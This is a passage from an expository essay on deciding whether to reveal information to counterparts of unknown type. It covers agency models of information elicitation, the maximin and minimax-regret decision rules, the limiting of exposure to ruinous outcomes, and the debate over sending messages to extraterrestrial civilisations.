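She should therefore expect counterparts to tell her about difficulties that justify giving them a larger share, but not about reasons to offer them less. Competition can help. According to Francetich and Schipper, Pram and Schipper (2025) designed an auction in which suppliers bid, learn what the other bids imply about possible costs, and then revise their own. The suppliers pool everything they are aware of, and the work goes to the right supplier.

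### Revealing that something can be measured

A player may also fail to realise that it could check something. *Information Elicitation in Agency Games* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that pays an agent to do a task and doesn't know that it could observe something related to his costs. The agent decides whether to tell the firm before he knows what the measurement will show, so his decision reveals nothing about his own costs. Telling the firm lets it pay him less for easy tasks, but it will also pay him more for hard ones, some of which he would otherwise have turned down.

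For example, suppose the firm gains 10 from each finished repair. Half of the repairs are in new buildings and cost the agent nothing. The rest are in old buildings and are equally likely to cost him anything from 0 to 8. The agent knows that the cost depends on the building's age. If the firm doesn't know this, its best single payment is 1, so he turns down seven in eight of the repairs in old buildings and earns 0.53 on average. If he tells the firm, it pays 5 for repairs in old buildings and nothing for those in new ones, and he earns 0.78 on average.

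If hard repairs cost at most 4, he should keep quiet. The firm then pays 3 for every repair and he earns 2.06, compared with 1 if he told the firm about the buildings. Wang and colleagues find more generally that the agent prefers to reveal the measure if it separates high costs from low ones strongly enough, and that the firm never loses by learning of it.

He may do better still by revealing a less accurate version. If the firm's records get the age of the building wrong one time in ten, his earnings in the first example rise from 0.78 to 0.81, because the firm sometimes pays him 4.56 for an easy repair. Wang and colleagues show that being able to add noise can lead an agent to reveal something he would otherwise conceal.

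Before either of them has seen the records, the holder should ask her counterpart how she could check his work. He may be willing to suggest a check if he doesn't yet know how it would turn out, but he won't suggest one he knows he would fail.

### Choosing without probabilities

Even with help, the holder may be unable to give probabilities to the types she knows about. Some decision rules don't need them. One, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Sharing the plan could lose her 6 and silence loses nothing, so she stays silent. The usual objection is that she would stay silent even if a partner could bring her 10,000.

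Another rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is to minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is how much more she could have got had she known the counterpart's type. Her regret is 6 if she shares with an exploiter and 10 if she stays silent with a partner, so she shares.

She can reduce her largest regret further by choosing at random. If she shares with probability s, her expected regret is 6s with an exploiter and 10(1 − s) with a partner. Both equal 3.75 when s is 0.625.

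An odd weakness of the regret rule is that an option she would never choose can change her decision. Suppose she could also set a trap, which would win her 5 in damages from an exploiter but lose her 20 with a partner. The trap is far too risky to use, but it raises her regret from sharing with an exploiter to 11, because she could have gained 5 instead of losing 6. Her largest regret from silence is still 10, so she now stays silent.

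### A type that is not on the list

Both rules need a complete list of types, even though they don't use probabilities. Suppose there could also be a counterpart who would cause her a loss of 1,000, for example by using the plan to get into her accounts and ruin her business.

| Rule | Partner and exploiter only | With a type that costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Least bad worst outcome | Stay silent | Stay silent |
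| Smallest largest regret | Share | Stay silent |
| Smallest largest regret, with chance allowed | Share with probability 0.625 | Share with probability 0.01 |

Expected payoffs are just as sensitive to the ruinous type. If partners and exploiters are equally likely, sharing has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. With a chance e of meeting the ruinous type, the expected payoff becomes 2(1 − e) − 1,000e, which is negative once e exceeds 2/1,002, or about 0.2%.

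One objection is that this reasoning would justify staying silent forever. Nobody can be sure that a stranger has less than a 0.2% chance of being ruinous. If 0.2% isn't enough to stop her, she can imagine a loss of a million, and then a chance of two in a million would be enough. Even with experience, she would need about 1,500 disclosures without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.2%.

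The holder could also imagine a stranger who would bring her 1,000 in some way she has never thought of. If he were as likely as the ruinous one, the two would cancel out. But she has some reason to think he is less likely, because her gain depends on what the plan can earn, while she could lose anything the counterpart can reach through it. If the rate is 0.2%, refusing is reasonable, since over 500 disclosures worth 2 each she would gain about 1,000 and expect to lose 1,000 once.

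A better answer is to limit what she exposes. Suppose she runs one trial shipment through a separate company, which caps her loss at 20, and the trial is worth only 0.5 to her. The trial is worthwhile as long as the chance of the ruinous type is below 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%, which is 12 times the earlier limit. She needs to list only what she could lose, which is easier than listing who might harm her and how, although this list can have gaps too. Staged exposure has the same advantage, as long as no single stage gives access to everything.

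She should also prefer steps she can reverse, since she can share the information later but can't take back a disclosure. Suppose the chance of the ruinous type is 0.1%, so that sharing now is worth about 1. Suppose also that a year of watching the counterpart would expose half of the ruinous ones, and that the delay would reduce the value of sharing from 2 to 1.8. Waiting is then worth about 1.3. If she learned nothing in that year, she would lose only the 0.2.

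### Whether to transmit to the stars

Astronomers disagree about whether to send messages to other civilisations (METI) as well as search for their signals (SETI). Nobody can list the possible listeners, and there have been no earlier encounters from which to estimate probabilities. *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* recounts that after the first interstellar radio message left Arecibo in 1974, the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle publicly proposed a ban.

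Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of transmitting as

p × M − C

where p is the probability that someone detects the signal, M is the average value of the response to humanity, and C is the cost. The dispute is mainly about whether M is positive or negative.

Under the worst-case rule, humanity only listens. Under the regret rule, it compares the worst harm with the greatest benefit. The chance of detection multiplies both, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Anyone who thinks the harm of extinction would outweigh the benefit of the best possible gift should therefore only listen, unless transmitting doesn't affect the danger.

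*Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) argues for a moratorium on messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) until there is an international consensus. It says listening has no innate risk except culture shock, while nobody can claim that transmitting has none. Critics of METI also point to human societies that collapsed, at least culturally, after contact with a technologically stronger one.

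Advocates reply that Earth is already visible. Its radio signals have been leaking into space for nearly a century, and its city lights might also be detectable. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) adds that distant observers could detect life on Earth from the sunlight the planet reflects. On this view, any harm should have happened already.

*Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) reports the critics' claim that other civilisations can't detect the leakage, and that even the strongest emissions would look like passing events. Even if Earth is visible, that alone doesn't establish the advocates' conclusion. Leakage that began a century ago has travelled 100 light years, so no response to it could have reached us yet from more than about 50 light years away. Reflected light has revealed life on Earth for much longer, but a civilisation that worries only about technological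 rivals would not have reacted to it.

If the listeners already know about Earth, transmitting also has less to offer, because they could have made contact without being asked. Some advocates of transmitting answer that an older civilisation may have stopped using radio, or may be waiting for the younger one to speak. *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* argues more broadly that searching for signals makes no sense if every civilisation only listens. But this argument shows only that somebody should transmit, and an older and stronger civilisation would probably risk less by going first.

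Haqq-Misra objects to waiting for more information because he thinks only the discovery of another civilisation could settle whether contact is good or bad. A moratorium until the answer is known would then last until SETI succeeds. He offers a proof based on the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. The proof fails because it only restates the METI question as a question about whether a program stops, which can also be done with questions that are easy to answer. He would have to show that answering the METI question would also solve the halting problem.

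His informal point is more plausible, but information can be useful even if it doesn't answer every question. If engineers showed that nearby civilisations could already detect Earth's leakage, sending them signals would add little danger. If engineers showed that those civilisations could not detect it, the case for silence would be stronger.

Haqq-Misra also describes a neutral policy, which takes M to be zero. Transmitting is then worth −C, so governments have no reason to pay for it, but private sponsors may fund it themselves. Searching and sending would both continue until one succeeded, and then all sending would stop while the world discussed what to do. But nobody could recall the messages already on their way. If people sent a message every year to a star 50 light years away, they would have sent about 100 messages before the first reply could arrive.

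The preference for reversible steps favours listening first, since humanity can transmit later but can't withdraw a signal. Haqq-Misra expects new telescopes to identify better targets, so waiting may also make transmitting cheaper. But he fairly objects to waiting until humanity is "more evolved", which could take thousands of years, and asks why we should search at all if nobody intends to reply before then. A moratorium would avoid this objection if its terms included, from the start, the findings that would end it, such as a reliable estimate of how far away Earth's leakage can be detected.
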